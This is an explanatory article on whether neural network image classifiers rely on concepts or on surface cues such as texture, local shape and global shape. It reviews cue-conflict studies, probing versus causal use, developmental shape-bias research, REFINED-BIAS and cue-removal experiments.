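# Whether neural network outputs depend on concepts or on surface cues such as shape and texture

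## What it means for an output to depend on a concept

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "cat". Engineers train one by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody gives it a definition of a cat, so the network may respond to what makes something a cat or to something that usually comes with cats, such as fur, pointed ears or a sofa in the background. The difference shows when the network is given pictures unlike those it was trained on, and researchers have developed a range of tests to distinguish the possibilities.

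Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives from the previous layer into new numbers, which are its activations for a given picture. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, each responding to a local pattern, and its later layers combine those responses over wider areas. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches. Each layer passes information among the patches and one extra slot, the CLS token, which the network uses at the end to compute its label. A vision-language model learns from pictures together with text. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) tested one such model, CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. Many of the other networks in this field learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000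 categories.

### Concepts, cues and surface cues

A *cue* is any property of an input that helps predict the right answer. A *surface cue* is one you could specify by appearance or wording alone, such as a texture, a contour or a particular word. A *concept* is the category or property that a person would name as the reason for the answer, and it stays the same across many appearances. A tabby, a hairless sphynx and a line drawing of a cat share few surface cues, but a person would give the same reason for labeling each one a cat.

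An output depends on a concept to the extent that it stays the same when only the appearance changes, and changes when the category changes but the appearance hardly does. Both conditions are needed, because a network that answered "cat" to every picture would fully meet the first. A network receives only pixels, so everything it responds to is appearance of some kind, as is also true of eyes. The distinction between concepts and surface cues is still useful because it concerns how outputs behave when inputs change. Any finding about this dependence applies only to the changes that researchers have tested.

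The contrast between concept and surface is relative. The outline of a cow is a deeper cue than fur texture, since it stays the same when the hide, lighting or drawing style changes. But the outline is a surface cue compared with the category "cow", because a cow-shaped mug has the same outline and is not an animal.

### Why test accuracy cannot separate them

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside some labelled pictures at random, train on the rest, and count how many of the set-aside pictures it labels correctly. Suppose such a test has 1,000 pictures, and texture indicates the correct label in 950 of them but a different label in the other 50, as with a cat in a knitted suit.

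| Network | 950 pictures where texture and label agree | 50 pictures where they part | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only texture | 950 right | 0 right | 95% |
| Uses the concept, errs at random 5% of the time | about 903 right | about 47 right | 95% |

The two networks have the same overall accuracy but almost nothing else in common, and overall accuracy can't distinguish mixtures of them either. If a network follows texture on a random fraction $q$ of pictures and the concept on the rest, its overall accuracy is $0.95q + 0.95(1-q) = 0.95$ for any $q$. However, its score on the 50 awkward pictures is $47.5(1-q)$, which falls as reliance on texture grows. A larger test drawn in the same way would only measure the 95% more precisely.

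The contrast between 0 and 47 is so clear because the example assumes that the second network errs no more often on odd pictures than on ordinary ones. A cat in a knitted suit is probably harder for any viewer to recognize, so a score of 20 out of 50 would be difficult to interpret by itself. The wrong answers would help explain it, because a network that relies on texture names whatever the texture belongs to, while a merely confused network makes scattered errors. Ordinary datasets do not mark the 50 odd pictures, so someone has to find them, which is a large part of why researchers in this field make their own images.

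Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the objects to other positions, so it had learned location. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule. The result also depended on the type of network, because a convolutional network is designed in a way that would have prevented it from using location.

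Geirhos and colleagues call a rule of this kind a shortcut, meaning one that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Their review describes networks that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at a beach. It also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

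### A ladder of cues

Background and location are easy to recognise as the wrong reason for calling something a cow. Properties of the cow itself are harder to judge, and most of the research concerns these. They form a rough ladder:

- **Texture** is a repeating fine-grained pattern, such as fur or brickwork. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give a handy criterion: cut the picture into patches of various sizes, and the pattern is still recognisable in each, as with honeycomb. A network that used only texture would label a cowhide rug "cow".
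- **Local shape** is the form of small parts and contour fragments, such as an ear or a wheel rim. A network at this level would reject a plain patch of hide, but would accept a muzzle, some hooves and two ears strewn about the picture in any order.
- **Global shape** is the outline and the arrangement of parts of the whole object. A network at this level would reject the strewn parts and accept the mug.
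- **Category** is what a person means by the label. A network at this level would reject the mug and still accept a real cow lying half hidden behind a gate.

An experiment usually separates only some of these possibilities. If a network labels an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin as a cat, it may be using the whole outline or just the ears. "Shape" in a paper's title can mean either.

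Which cue in this order works best depends on the object. Kim and colleagues point out that an iPod and a comic book share a rectangular outline, so telling them apart requires smaller structures. For their test images, they sorted categories into those that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and those recognised mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. A network that identifies brain coral by its texture does roughly what a person does. Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as the intended rule depends on who is judging.

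### Present, decodable and used

A network can have information about ear shape without using it to label cats, so the following three claims each need their own evidence. The first is that ear shape is *present* in the input. The second is that it is *decodable* from the activations, meaning that a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose, can predict ear shape from them. The third is that the output *depends* on ear shape, meaning that the label would change if the ear shape, or the network's internal representation of it, were different.

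Presence is cheap. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, states that processing a signal cannot add information about anything:

$$I(h(X); M) \le I(X; M)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $h(X)$ the activations, $M$ the property of interest, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If no two inputs produce the same activations, no information is lost and the two sides are equal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes from this that, under a very mild assumption, the internal representations of language models such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the original sentence does. By the same reasoning, the pixels of a photograph already contain whatever the photograph reveals about the cat, so finding that information somewhere in a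 network is not a discovery about the network.

Decodability is a stronger claim than encoding because it limits how the property can be read out. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a representation encodes a property if their mutual information exceeds some small threshold, whether or not anything can read it out. Whether the property is decodable also depends on which family of readouts is allowed and how much error is tolerated, so a flexible probe may succeed where a linear one, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, fails. Use is a property of the function that the whole network computes from input to output, not of the representation or the probe.

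In brains, as in neural networks, information that can be decoded may not affect behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the object. They also cite language models that encode grammatical properties their training task did not require. They advise removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

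Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles. They ran the network on a picture with two objects and on a copy with one object deleted, then copied activations from one run into the other. In the middle layers, copying the activation of the object that both pictures shared changed the answer from "1" to "2", even though linear probes recovered the count poorly from object patches there. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations did not change the answer.

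So a probe can miss information that affects the output, or find information that doesn't. The study covers one trained network and very artificial pictures, and "poorly decodable" refers only to linear probes. A more flexible probe might have found the count in the middle layers, but the final-layer patches still would not have affected the answer.

### From children's words to networks

Before these networks existed, developmental psychologists studied which property of an object children rely on when they learn its name. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar U-shaped wooden object about five centimetres wide and called it a "dax". With the object still in view, they asked which of two others was also a dax. The alternatives differed from the original in size, in material (cloth-covered wood or sponge) or in shape.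 Both the object and the word were new, so participants could not rely on earlier associations between them. Children and adults extended the word to things of the same shape and largely ignored size and texture. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias.

Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, repeated the experiment with Gable, a border collie who could fetch 43 of 54 toys by name. After ten minutes with a dax, Gable extended the word to other objects by size in all ten trials. After 39 days with it, he tended to extend the word by texture. In this one dog, fetching the right toy did not show which property he had linked to the word.

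Choosing by shape also does not show whether a child has the concept. In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, a review of thirty years of this research, Kucker, Samuelson, Smith and colleagues ask whether extending a name by shape amounts to understanding a noun, and answer "probably no". They regard the shape bias as a first best guess about a new category. People eventually know much more about cups than their shape. Very young children recognise things largely by telltale parts, such as duck bills, cat whiskers and car wheels, and learn to abstract the whole three-dimensional shape relatively late.

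Psychologists also disagree about why children prefer shape. *How Specific is the Shape Bias?* (2003) reports that three-year-olds chose by shape even when the experimenter gave no name and asked only for an object of the same kind, and concludes that children treat shape as a sign of kind. Kucker and colleagues put more weight on learned regularities between words and the things they name. The dispute about networks is similar, because the same choices can come from an association with a surface property or from a belief about what the property indicates.

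In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave the children's test to Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each trial used three photographs, showing a probe object, an object of the same shape in another colour, and an object of the same colour in another shape. The researchers gave the probe the label of whichever of the other two photographs produced more similar activations in the network's last layer. Smith supplied pictures from earlier experiments with children, which made 50 triples from ten sets of objects on five backgrounds. Inception matched the probe by shape in 68% of cases on these triples. It did so in 97% of cases on 30 triples that the researchers gathered from the web, such as a silver tuning fork with a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The result varied considerably with the pictures, so neither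 percentage is a fixed property of the network.

Ritter and colleagues then trained Inception 15 times, changing only the random starting values. All 15 networks reached nearly identical accuracy. Their preference for shape on the laboratory pictures averaged 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, and within a single training run it varied by as much as three standard deviations. The correlation between shape preference and accuracy was 0.15, too weak to distinguish from zero, but the accuracies varied too little for this to be a strong test. Ritter and colleagues call the variability in shape preference large, but one standard deviation is only two or three of the 50 triples tested, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Even so, nearly equal accuracy did not determine how much the networks relied on shape. Barrett and Ritter (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Neural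 Networks using Cognitive Psychology*, concluded that researchers should test many training runs before generalising, just as psychologists do not generalise from one subject.

That article also describes the networks as preferring shape to "colour or texture", although the test set shape against colour only. Tartaglini and colleagues note that this limited comparison may explain the early finding of a shape preference, since a network that ignores colour could still be relying on texture.

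## Images in which shape and texture disagree

To test shape against texture rather than colour, researchers need pictures whose shape and texture suggest different categories, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. These are called *cue conflict* images. Most later work uses the set that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues built for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018).

Many researchers then believed that a convolutional network recognises a car by assembling edges into wheels and windows, and those into a car. Other findings suggested that networks rely on texture, since they could classify pictures with a scrambled layout but did badly on sketches. Geirhos and colleagues first tested this by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and edge drawings. People recognised both much better than networks did. But the networks had been trained only on photographs,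 and networks tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture. Cue-conflict images partly avoid this problem because their statistics are closer to those of photographs. A network's answer also shows which cue it followed.

### Making a cat out of elephant skin

The images were made from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds (ten for each of 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle, cat, clock and truck) and 48 photographs of textures (three for each category). The elephant texture is a close-up of skin. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their texture is a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers used only pictures that all four networks under test classified correctly, so a network's later failure to answer "cat" could not be explained by the original photograph of the cat.

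They merged the pictures by style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the manner of another. A trained convolutional network processes the object picture and the texture picture, and a program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it roughly meets two conditions. Its activations in a deep layer should match those of the object picture, which preserves the layout. Its filters should also respond together in the same proportions as they do on the texture picture. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, the program matches the quantity

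$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

for every pair of filters. The sum runs over all positions, so $G$ records which local patterns occur together but not where they occur. This is a reasonable way to define texture, but a "local pattern" can be a chair leg as easily as a patch of fur.

The set has $16 \times 16 \times 5 = 1{,}280$ images, five for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category, because those cues do not conflict.

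Ten people took the test in a dark cabin. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise meant to cut short further processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that there was "no right or wrong answer". The four networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 labels to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

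The *shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50's top label for a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant". Deeper, wider and more compressed networks also favoured texture, as did one trained on a different collection of photographs, Open Images. These results are for networks of the 2010s.

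### What the ratio leaves out

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as if it had named the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%, although it recognises either cue in only 10% of pictures. Becoming worse at recognising textures can therefore raise a network's shape bias.

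*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of many newer systems on images in which shape and texture disagree. It gives how often each system's answer matched either cue, and the shape bias, which is the share of those matching answers that named the shape. Multiplying the two gives the share of all images for which the system named the shape. The remaining matching answers named the texture.

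| System | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22% | 15% | 52% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 45% | 29% | 35% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 21% | 15% | 57% |
| CLIP with a large vision transformer | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| A similar CLIP transformer after further training on ImageNet | 32% | 27% | 56% |
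| GPT-4V | 48% | 33% | 36% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68% | 61% | 28% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 74% | 53% | 19% |

InstructBLIP has the highest shape bias in the table, but InternVL-Chat named the shape more often. ViT-B/16 and the CLIP transformer with further ImageNet training named the shape about equally often, yet ViT-B/16's shape bias is 13 points higher, almost entirely because the CLIP transformer named the texture more often.

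### Transformers and vision-language models

The last three systems in the table can answer questions in words. Most such systems join a vision encoder, often CLIP's, which turns the picture into activations, to a large language model. Gavrikov and colleagues showed each system a picture and asked it to reply with the letter of the option, out of 16, that best described it. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. GPT-4V fell outside this range and refused to answer for about a tenth of the pictures. Among the models that could do both tasks, shape bias averaged 63.9% when they were asked for a short caption instead, compared with 61.6% for multiple choice.

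CLIP with a ResNet-50 showed no more shape bias than an ordinary ResNet-50, so learning from captions does not by itself produce a preference for shape. The language model also affects the result, since complete systems ranged from 9.5 points less shape bias than their own vision encoders to 7.4 points more. The three systems whose answer probabilities were measured almost always assigned nearly all the probability to one option. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable answers for only 17.7% of the pictures. Its encoder may pass on information about both cues, but the answer probabilities usually contain little evidence of the losing cue.

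If a system takes instructions, a user might ask it to attend to shape. The researchers tried the prompt "Identify the primary shape in the image" and the same prompt with "texture" in place of "shape". The shape prompt often gave results close to those of the neutral question, while the texture prompt had a larger effect. They then had another language model write prompts, told it the resulting scores and let it try again. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, these prompts gave shape biases from 49% to 72%, with little change in accuracy. The neutral question gave 68%, so the prompts could shift the model further towards texture than towards shape. The search used the test images, so it shows only that such prompts exist.

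Editing the picture had a much larger effect than rewording the question. Adding visual noise, which hides fine texture, raised the same model's shape bias to 91.7%, and cutting the picture into small squares and shuffling them lowered it to 6.1%, though both edits reduced accuracy. People are also hard to redirect by instruction. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, ten people tried to ignore the shape and name the texture, but their shape bias fell only to about 70%, according to Gavrikov and colleagues.

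All these systems date from 2024 or earlier. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested current open models, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4, on seven conflicts other than shape against texture, such as left against right or an object against a word written over it. The conflict closest to shape against texture combined the coarse, blurred layout of one picture with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, and four representative models chose it between 42% and 60% of the time. Fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture, so these figures do not measure shape bias. They do show that current models still weigh visual cues differently from people and from one another.

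In this later study, prompts could make all four models choose the left or right picture almost every time, but when asked for the coarse picture, the models chose it only 57% to 68% of the time. Linear probes on the activations that represent the picture only weakly recovered several of the cues that resisted prompting. The researchers then trained a few extra inputs to the vision encoder, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With these inputs, the models made the intended choice between coarse and fine 87% to 99% of the time. A model that ignores an instruction to use a cue may therefore lack a readable representation of that cue rather than strongly prefer the other one.

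### Objections to the images

A measure of shape bias is informative only if each picture contains one clean shape and one clean texture that are equally easy to recognise. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the pictures do not meet this standard and that the human test was also flawed.

**Textures that contain shapes.** One conflict image combines the shape of a boat with a "texture" of chairs in which the chairs' contours are visible. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised the shape of part of a chair. Kim and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing categories. If the conflict images measure shape recognition, the categories that networks recognise well by shape in them should also be recognised well in silhouettes and edge drawings. The correlation held mainly for edge drawings and was poor for silhouettes.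 Recognition of the supposed textures also correlated with recognition of shape. So a "shape" answer on these images is better evidence of sensitivity to local contours than to the whole outline, and some "texture" answers depend on contours too.

Style transfer repaints the entire picture, so the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. According to Burgert and colleagues, a convolutional network pools evidence from all positions, which favours the texture category because it covers more area. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on a version of the images, developed by Tartaglini and colleagues, with the background texture masked out. Shape-bias scores rose consistently and substantially, by about as much as they rise when a network trains on images with randomised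 textures. The networks had not changed, so this part of their measured texture bias came from the images.

In another control experiment in the original study, Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of texture pictures and placed them on a white background, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. They considered these results much harder to interpret because the pictures do not separate shape from texture as clearly. The masking result makes it seem less likely that the weaker bias was peculiar to this control.

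People answered by clicking silhouette icons. Someone unsure how to classify a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin could match its outline to the cat icon. The control in which people tried to ignore shape does not rule this out, because it used the same icons. The size of the effect is unknown because neither Burgert and colleagues nor the original study reports results for the same images with written labels instead of icons.

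The shape and texture in conflict images can be hard to recognize. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both, participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. In one image, an elephant-skin texture makes the shape of a keyboard hard to see, and in another, a texture of clocks does the same to the shape of a bear.

This puts the right baseline for the human score well above 50%. Suppose that a person can see the shape in 78% of pictures and the texture in 42%, independently. They name whichever one they can see, and choose at random when they can see both. This person has no preference, but would name the shape in about 62% of pictures and the texture in about 26%, for a shape bias of about 71%. The actual human score was 95.9%, so people very probably do prefer shape on these images.

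Translating 1,000 labels into 16 categories can discard a network's top answer. If its top three labels are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and rabbit is not among the categories, its answer is recorded as "cat". Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the top answer among all labels matched the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, on average. With the restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape bias may change less for an individual network than these averages suggest. ResNet-50's was just under 20% with all labels and 22% with the restricted set. The restriction matters most for claims about how well a network recognises either cue.

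Burgert and colleagues also object to using images with conflicting cues to infer which cue a network relies on. A network may label an odd picture "elephant" because the elephant skin is its most conspicuous feature, yet still depend mostly on shape in ordinary photographs. They propose removing one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy falls.

### REFINED-BIAS

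Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which shows each cue by itself. It has 300 images in each of 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. To make a shape image, a program finds the object in a photograph, blurs its interior to suppress the texture and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. People then removed images that had come out badly, although the main results were similar without this step.

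The score uses the network's full ranking of labels. If the correct label has rank $r_i$ for image $i$, the network's shape sensitivity over $N$ shape images is

$$S_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Texture sensitivity $S_{\text{texture}}$ is the same average over the texture images. A correct label scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second place and 0.01 in hundredth place. The shape preference, $S_{\text{shape}}/(S_{\text{shape}}+S_{\text{texture}})$, resembles the older ratio, but it is reported with both sensitivities, so readers can distinguish a network that recognises almost nothing from one that recognises a great deal.

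Sixty-six people rated the new set of images, and another 22 rated the old set. Fleiss' kappa measures how much the raters agreed. It is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | New images, shape | New images, texture | Older images, shape | Older images, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people (kappa) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
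| People's accuracy | 99% | 87% | 78% | 42% |
| Average accuracy of ImageNet convolutional networks, all labels | 46% | 63% | 4% | 21% |

Some of the improvement in the bottom row is automatic, because each new image has a single right answer, whereas a conflict image contains two cues and a network's top answer can match only one of them. This does not affect the human figures, because people labelled both cues in each conflict image. The raters came from the researchers' laboratory and personal contacts, which probably matters little for recognising objects such as an hourglass.

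Several conclusions changed with the new test:

- **ResNet-50.** Its texture preference disappears. Its shape sensitivity is 0.563 and its texture sensitivity 0.568, where the older images gave it a texture bias of 78%.
- **Adversarial training.** This method trains a network on images with tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it. On the older images it appeared to produce a strong shape bias, up to 74% for one ResNet-50. That network's shape sensitivity is only 0.43, lower than the 0.56 of the ordinary version. Across 12 such networks, the new test found no significant change in preference.
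- **Training meant to encourage shape.** Three networks trained to favour shape did not differ significantly from the baseline on the older images (p = 0.18). On the new ones they showed a higher shape preference (p = 0.018).
- **Lower numerical precision.** Storing a network's numbers with fewer bits raised its shape bias on the older images even as its accuracy fell. On the new images, sensitivity to both cues fell.
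- **Shape and accuracy.** The older images gave contradictory answers about whether shape-biased networks are more accurate on ImageNet. Among ResNet-50s with different training, the more texture-biased ones did better, but among different architectures the more shape-biased ones did. With the new images, shape preference went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50s, so did sensitivity to each cue.

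The adversarial case is the most persuasive because it shows a limitation of the ratio affecting real networks. The result for ResNet-50 calls for more caution. REFINED-BIAS compares how well a network recognises the contours of an hourglass with how well it recognises the surface of a strawberry. Equal scores do not show which cue the network would follow if both appeared in one picture. They would indicate equal use of the two cues only if the tasks were equally hard, and people found the shape images easier.

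The validation is also partly circular, because Kim and colleagues judged the test by whether it gave the results they expected from each type of training. When they used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, the training meant to encourage reliance on shape no longer had a significant effect. They take this as a reason to choose distinctive categories, but the results may then not extend to the many objects that lack both. White contours on black are also unlike photographs, the same problem that led researchers to use conflict images, although the networks' 46% accuracy suggests that it is now less severe.

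### Solid objects

Contour drawings leave out some of the cues that make an object look solid. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) point out that many tests of shape against texture concern the external contour, but people also get shape from internal contours, shading and the shadows on an object's own surface. These cues matter more from unusual viewpoints. For example, a mug seen from directly above has a nearly circular outline, like a plate, but its shading shows that it is deep.

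Baker and colleagues made their images from ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional computer models. They replaced the models' textures and rendered 120,000 pictures from many viewpoints, with and without shading. Because they applied textures to models rather than to finished photographs, they could control geometry, surface and light separately, which style transfer does not allow. They conclude that three-dimensional shape cues affect people and networks differently. A network's score on outlines, whether low or high, is therefore incomplete evidence about its use of shape.

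### What remains of the texture claim

The original measurement is repeatable. On the same images, Gavrikov and colleagues obtained 22.3% for ResNet-50, against the original 22.1%. Results for other networks vary more. Kim and colleagues report about 26% for AlexNet, where the first study had 42.9%, presumably because they used a differently trained copy. Both figures are still far below the human score. Some of the older networks also favour texture when each cue appears alone. AlexNet's sensitivities in REFINED-BIAS are 0.36 for shape and 0.56 for texture, and VGG-16's are 0.55 and 0.67. The evidence supports the claim that several standard ImageNet networks give more weight to texture, relative to shape, than people do, but not the stronger claim that such networks in general cannot use shape, or that they mostly depend on texture in ordinary photographs.

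Researchers still disagree about what causes texture bias. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which process a picture in a single pass from input to output, are texture-biased because of their architecture and that more data will not change this. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the bias to the training data, because the same ResNet-50 architecture reached a shape bias of 81% after training on images with randomised textures. After similar training on captions, CLIP's vision transformer had a shape bias of 60% and its ResNet-50 had 21%, which supports the architectural explanation, although the transformer was also much larger. But further training on ImageNet lowered a CLIP transformer's shape bias from 60% to 32% with its architecture unchanged. Architecture may make some cues easier to learn, but the 81% result is hard to reconcile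 with a texture bias that no training data could remove.

Shape bias also predicts other behaviour only modestly. Across 86 networks, Doshi and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.62 with robustness to visual noise, 0.32 with a tendency to classify by the object and not its background, and 0.64 with scores on their own test, which rearranges the same picture parts into different objects. Training on images with randomised textures greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on scores on that test. They also traced which pixels had most influenced one network trained this way, and found that its decisions still often depended on small, texture-rich fragments.

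## Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measure a network's *reliance* on a cue by weakening or removing the cue and recording how much performance falls. They use this method as an alternative to conflict images, which show only the network's *preference* when cues disagree. Cues seldom disagree in ordinary photographs.

A network can always prefer one cue when cues conflict, yet not rely on that cue to classify ordinary images. Suppose a network scores each label by adding points: 4 for the category of a recognisable texture, 3 for the category of a recognisable shape, and 2 for some wrong label that stray details always suggest. The network labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", by 4 points to 3, so its shape bias is zero. But it still labels an ordinary photograph of a cat "cat" after the fur texture is smoothed away, by 3 points to 2.

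The same network also gives the right answer without shape, by 4 points to 2, and fails only when both cues are removed. Removing one cue at a time would suggest that it relies on neither. So a large fall in accuracy is evidence that a network needs the missing cue, but a small fall may only mean that another cue compensates.

### Shuffling, smoothing and removing colour

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and altered them in four ways. They cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape. Shuffling a 6×6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur while keeping strong edges fairly sharp. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

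Twenty people each saw one version of each photograph, for the same brief time as in the cue-conflict experiment. They chose one of 16 category names, written out instead of shown as silhouette icons, or clicked "not clear". The networks classified the same pictures, and their answers counted as correct only if they gave the right category a probability above 50%. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

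| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. For the basic ResNet50, only the fine grid result supports ranking local shape above texture, because the texture filter reduced accuracy slightly more than the coarse shuffle did. The modern version, which has the same architecture but was trained for longer on more heavily altered pictures, kept more than twice as much accuracy on the fine grid. Modern training helped some other networks less, and on the same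 grid EfficientNet kept 24% of its accuracy and MobileNetV3 kept 22%.

The gap between people and networks depends partly on the scoring rule. When Burgert and colleagues used each network's most probable category as its answer, ConvNeXtV2 kept 75% of its accuracy on the fine grid, almost the same as people. The basic ResNet50 still kept only 36%.

They then trained ResNet50s on other kinds of pictures. Because the datasets had different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that chance became 0 and accuracy on the original pictures became 1:

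$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

On five collections of natural photographs, shuffling reduced performance the most. On medical images, removing colour caused a large fall in most collections, including tissue slides, blood cells and skin lesions. Chest X-rays were the exception because they have no colour. On satellite and aerial images, texture filtering caused a substantial fall in all five collections, and shuffling did less harm than it did to natural photographs. This makes sense for categories such as farmland and residential areas, which have a typical pattern more than a typical outline.

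The networks in this comparison had the same architecture, so the differences must come from the images and the training. Pretraining on ImageNet also reduced the harm from removing texture or colour in satellite images by up to 20%. This adds to the evidence that architecture alone does not determine which cue a convolutional network uses.

### Unequal doses

Comparing the harm from two edits is fair only if the edits remove similar amounts of useful information. Burgert and colleagues scored the altered pictures to check that each edit had its intended effect. Their texture score combines the contrast within small windows and the share of the picture's energy in fine detail. Their shape score compares the edges before and after the edit. An unaltered picture scores 1 on both.

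| Edit | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 6×6 shuffle | 1.00 | 0.18 |

By these scores, the filter leaves about half of the texture and the shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape, so a network that relied equally on both would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. A crude correction is to divide each loss of accuracy by the share of the cue removed. The basic ResNet50 lost 20% of its accuracy when the filter removed 48% of the texture score, a ratio of about 0.4. It lost 72% when the shuffle removed 82% of the shape score, a ratio of about 0.9. This still suggests that the network relies more on local shape than on texture, but the correction assumes, without good reason, that accuracy falls in proportion to the share removed and that the two scores are comparable.

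The scores are also imperfect measures of what the edits remove. The shape score compares edges at the same position in both pictures, so it falls when an intact ear moves to another corner. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that moving a whole photograph five pixels sideways substantially lowers this kind of score, although the object remains equally recognisable. The texture score has a maximum of 1, so it cannot rise when shuffling adds fine detail.

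Shuffling does add detail, because every border between misplaced tiles is a false edge. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying the tile borders from a shuffled picture onto the original and leaving everything else in place. With an 8×8 grid, the results were:

| | Borders only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.55 | 0.34 |
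| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

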